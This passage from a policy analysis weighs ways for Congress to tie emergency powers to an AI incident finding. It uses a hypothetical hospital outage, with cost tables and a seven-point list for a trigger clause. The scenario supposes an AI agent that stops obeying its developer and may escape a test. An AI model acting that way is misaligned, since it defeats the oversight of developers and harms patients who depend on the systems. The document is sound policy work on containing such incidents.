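| Cost of the outage | $90 million | $100 million |
| Cost to the 900 other hospitals | $450 million | None |
| Total | $540 million | $100 million |
| Total if the outage spreads quickly | $540 million | At least $660 million |
| Cost of lost scan reading in a false alarm | $45 million | None |

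The result depends heavily on how fast the problem spreads. Suppose the number of affected hospitals doubles every two hours from 10 a.m. until officials stop the agent. During the six-hour wait, the number rises from 40 to 320. The 280 additional hospitals each lose at least $2 million while they restore their records, which adds at least $560 million and makes the broad design cheaper.

Congress could remove most of that disadvantage by letting the Secretary sign a 72-hour order together with the finding. If officials already knew which agent to stop, the separate design would also stop it at 10 a.m., and the total would be $90 million. If they didn't, the broad design wouldn't help much either, because they wouldn't know which model to suspend.

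Now suppose it was a false alarm. At 10 a.m. on March 10, investigators discover that a faulty update to the hospitals' record software caused the outage, and that the agent had only been trying to reconnect. Under the broad design, the other 900 hospitals have lost a day of scan reading, at a cost of $45 million. The narrower order has disconnected the agent only at hospitals where it couldn't do much anyway. Under both designs, the government has paid for experts and spent a day investigating the wrong cause.

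If the fault also affected the scan reader, the narrow order would leave it running, and patients could get wrong results until officials issued a wider order. The dollar figures leave out deaths and injuries, which could result from six more hours without medication records or from ten days of slower scans.

Ending the emergency is where the designs differ most. Suppose the 40 hospitals need relaxed billing deadlines until April 30 to clear their backlog. Under the broad design, the Secretary can end the finding on March 19, which restores the scan reader but cuts off the billing relief six weeks early. Or the Secretary can keep the finding in place until April 30, which leaves 900 hospitals without a working product for 42 more days at a cost of $1.89 billion. With separate findings, the model order ends on March 19 and the billing relief on April 30. (Section 1135 waivers for the hospitals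 would still need paired declarations under current law.)

Ten days is a plausible time for a repair. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and users got the model back on July 1. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and a similar fallback would reduce the disruption to the 900 hospitals. The Kill Switch bill would make the Homeland Security Secretary consider rules for moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. Hospitals would need to test the changeover before an emergency.

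### What a sound trigger clause should contain

Congress would need to settle seven points for each power that it ties to an AI emergency finding.

1. **The test.** Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues would justify acting before confirmed harm if the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organization can see both the danger and its results. Those conditions are a good start, but a clause also needs facts that officials can check quickly. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that broad legal standards can be impractical to apply under time pressure. For the hospital case, the test could be that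 an AI agent no longer obeys its developer and has disrupted care at five or more hospitals, or probably will within 72 hours. It should expressly cover an agent that escapes from a test, a point that the Kill Switch bill leaves unclear.

2. **The decider.** The clause should name one official for each power, and a deputy who can act at 3 a.m. The Commerce Secretary might decide whether to restrict a model, while the HHS Secretary decides whether hospitals need more time to file claims. They should be able to act on the same evidence at the same meeting.

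3. **The scope.** An order should identify the system, the functions it covers, and the places or users affected. "All products from this developer" would rarely be justified when one agent is causing the trouble.

4. **The end date.** Automatic effects could last 14 days, and a first order against a model 72 hours. Other powers need dates based on their own purpose, with a wind-down period if people will depend on them. Gruetzemacher cautions that officials should eliminate the threat before lifting containment, or the incident could start again. An order should therefore include the conditions for switching the system back on and name who will check them.

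5. **Renewal.** The official should have to make a new written finding for each power, using current facts. The loss of unrelated funding shouldn't count as a reason to renew. If an affected program needs more time after the danger has passed, the official should use its wind-down period.

6. **Review.** A developer should be able to ask for reconsideration immediately and reach a judge within days, while the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. Hospitals and other users should be able to submit evidence too, since a shutdown may harm them more than the developer. After the emergency, an independent reviewer should publish what officials got wrong, including any false alarm.

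7. **A public list of dependent rules.** One agency should keep a list of every law, regulation, order and contract term that depends on the finding, with its end date and the official responsible. Without one, people would have to search for the links themselves, as they do for section 319. Congress could also provide that an agency rule takes effect through the finding only if it was on the list before the emergency began. An agency that wanted to add a rule during the emergency would have to publish a separate finding and give that rule its own end date.
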